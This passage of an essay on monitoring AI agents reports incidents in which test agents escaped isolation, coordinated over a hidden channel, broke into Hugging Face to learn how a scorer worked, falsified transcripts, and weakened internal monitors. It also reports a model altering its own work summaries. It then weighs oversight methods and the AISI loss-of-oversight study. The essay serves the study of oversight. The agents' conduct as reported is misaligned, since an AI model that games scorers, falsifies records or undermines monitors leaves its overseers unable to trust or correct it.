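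An early alert helps only if it leads to action. According to Diario TI, OpenAI doesn't page people around the clock for every alert because of false alarms. Only alerts about frontier training runs can page a responder at any hour. Alerts about other work go out during office hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex use. The July agents escaped during an evaluation, so under those rules an alert at night might have waited until morning. Some critical alerts, however, can pause the work automatically.

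A second incident, in September, is better evidence because the monitors were running at the time. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. The public accounts don't make clear which layer of monitoring caught the model, so the detection can't be credited to reading activations.

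No one can calculate a monitoring system's miss rate from an incident it caught. The calculation requires a set of known violations, including some that the designers hadn't seen, and a count of how many the system missed. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. No false-alarm rate seems to be public either, only evidence that false alarms are frequent enough for paging to be restricted.

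In the one comparison OpenAI published, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. If Sol also does the reviewing in practice, the Checker comes from the same company as its Subjects and is older than one of them, GPT-6 Astra. The experiments on shared errors give reasons to worry about both the common developer and the age gap, and they make the unreported miss rate more important.

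The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside evaluators found gaps in an earlier version of the system that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their summary.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it uses to continue its own work. A Checker that read only the summary would see the altered version. OpenAI cautioned that these cases don't indicate how often its models misbehave.

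Using a monitor's alarms in training can also destroy the evidence that the monitor depends on. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the model hide its intent. So when a training sample sets off the monitors, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the sample. This removes one incentive for concealment, but training can then keep rewarding behaviour that the monitors have caught. Guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September offer a partial solution. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders without access to the model's reasoning would penalise attempts to exploit a test.

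### What investigators learned from 1,200 agents

The July incident also shows how much outsiders can learn from what agents write. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

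OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often started looking for a way to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. But they hesitated to submit these answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any obtained in the wrong way.

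The agents were wrong. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the answers would have passed. The agents' mistaken belief was plain from their written reasoning but would not have shown in a log of their actions. Knowing about this belief also helps predict what agents will do next, because an agent that only wanted the answers would have had no reason to continue.

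METR was reading text, so it couldn't directly test whether the agents' stated motives had produced their behaviour, but the agents' actions support that explanation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the group, which makes little sense if each one only wanted an answer to submit. The transcripts also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and joining anyway.

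The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they researched ways of falsifying them, and some succeeded. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications, counting only those the investigators detected. The Checker therefore can't assume that a transcript is accurate just because the Subject's operator supplies it in good faith. OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them later. This would preserve what the system recorded, but it wouldn't help if an agent had made the original entry misleading.

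The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". One automated classifier had so much trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators combined the two categories. They also don't know why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and their data missed a small part of the activity. Their analysis covered only agents that had used the message board, so it can't show how those agents differed from the thousands that never did.

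Readers have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning. METR says it noted in its report any redactions important to its conclusions.

Even a complete transcript may show what an agent considered without explaining its choice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two agents weakened parts of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October. OpenAI could say that both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but it had no "satisfying explanation" for what they did.

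### What 25 experts expected

Two months before the Hugging Face incident, the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how oversight might get worse. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature, did their own analysis, and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

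UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. They work because models reason in text, have limited ability to game tests, and represent information internally in ways that people can partly interpret. Any of these properties could disappear as developers build new systems. The study identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and finds that newer methods aren't mature enough to compensate.

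The experts disagreed on several points that affect what a Checker can rely on:

- whether models that reason in activations will replace models that reason in text
- whether watching and blocking an agent's actions is enough to prevent harm
- whether a model's behaviour in a scenario designed to tempt it into misbehaving reveals much about its behaviour elsewhere
- whether a model trained to be honest or transparent stays that way in real use

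Interviews are a good way to find possible failures, especially when some of the experts work at companies that don't publish everything they know. They can't establish how likely a failure is or how soon it will happen. The 25 experts' views also aren't independent, because people in the same field read the same papers and discuss the same worries. The main conclusion also draws on the literature and the institute's own analysis, so it doesn't show how many of the experts would endorse it.

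Later evidence supports some of their concerns. The institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a sharp rise in what a model can work out without writing it down. The summary had also listed four places where overseers need to look: activations, chains of thought, actions and communication between agents. In July, the agents coordinated through a channel that OpenAI didn't know it had to watch. Neither development shows that the other predicted losses will follow.

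UK AISI adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Measuring miss rates again for each new model and publishing them would be one way to notice such a loss.

### Judging agents by their results

If reading text is becoming less reliable and reading activations isn't yet good enough, it may be better not to depend on either. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper, argues that permission to use an AI system should depend on checked results, monitoring and accountability, without requiring anyone to explain the system's internals first. It compares AI systems to surgeons. A hospital relies on exams, supervised practice, a record of outcomes, malpractice liability and the power to withdraw a licence, and doesn't need a theory of how a surgeon thinks.

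The paper sets six conditions for each use of a system. The use must fall within a defined domain, someone must be able to check the outputs, and someone must monitor the system after release. There must also be a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Failing any one condition blocks the use, however well the system does on the rest.

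The paper argues against relying on a model's internals. It argues that inspecting them is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because knowing about a problem doesn't fix it. It cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well hazard information could be detected in a model's internals and how well the model's output reflected it.

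Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, show how this can work in mathematics. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. It said yes, and when they pressed it for proof it produced a Pratt certificate, which lets anyone confirm that a number N is prime without trusting whoever made the claim. The certificate gives the prime factors of N − 1 and a number a, called a witness. The Checker confirms two things about the remainders left after dividing by N:

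- a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1.
- For every prime factor p of N − 1, a^((N−1)/p) leaves some other remainder.

For N = 7 and a = 3, the prime factors of N - 1 = 6 are 2 and 3. Dividing 3^6 = 729 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3^3 = 27 leaves 6 and 3^2 = 9 leaves 2, so 7 passes the test. The test works because the powers of 3 must then leave six different remainders before they repeat, and none of these shares a factor with 7. These remainders are all the numbers from 1 to 6, so 7 has no smaller divisor except 1.

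The prime factors of 474,397,530, one less than 474,397,531, are 2, 3, 5 and 251, so the Checker needs only five such calculations. As with Freivalds' matrix check, the Checker doesn't need to know how Claude found the certificate.

Their second example, a legal dispute, is harder to check. The model turned 164 pages of court briefs into a map of 40 arguments and the relations between them, then wrote a program to verify the map. The program confirms that every relation links two arguments that exist, but it can't confirm that the model understood the law. It also reports that the arguments' time order is consistent, although the printed code doesn't test this. Bowers and Ludäscher include the model's warning that checking legal accuracy requires an expert. A Checker that accepts a Subject's evidence therefore has to examine the test as well as the result, particularly if the Subject wrote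 both.

The July incident shows a similar weakness. If METR is right about the scorer, agents given impossible tasks could have submitted the expected answers and passed. Someone who judged them by their scores would have concluded that they were skilled and obedient. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that models can game evaluations and recommends using several independent kinds of evaluator. This would help, but evaluators that see only results would still miss cheating that leaves the results looking right.

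A good track record also rules out less than it seems to. If an agent completes n tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, provided that future tasks resemble past ones. After 10,000 such tasks, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 serious failures in the next million tasks. Surgeons also keep the same brain from year to year, while companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Hundreds of copies of an agent can also make the same bad decision at once, as they did in July, whereas a bad surgeon operates on one patient at a time.

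Liability comes later still. It can compensate people for a breach and encourage companies to be careful, but it can't stop an attack already under way. It also depends on knowing who did what, which is harder if agents can falsify their records, and some harms may be impossible to compensate. OpenAI says certain failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, or too consequential to risk there. It therefore has auditing agents search for them in advance by changing a model's tasks and surroundings and watching how it responds.

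These objections show that some checking has to happen before the result, but not that it has to involve a model's internals. A monitor that reads actions can stop an agent from leaving a sandbox without explaining its activations, and *The Open-Box Fallacy* already requires monitoring. Checking internals becomes important if an agent can do the harmful part of its planning without writing it down and then act too quickly or too innocuously for such a monitor to notice. OpenAI's published results don't show whether its probes would catch such an agent.
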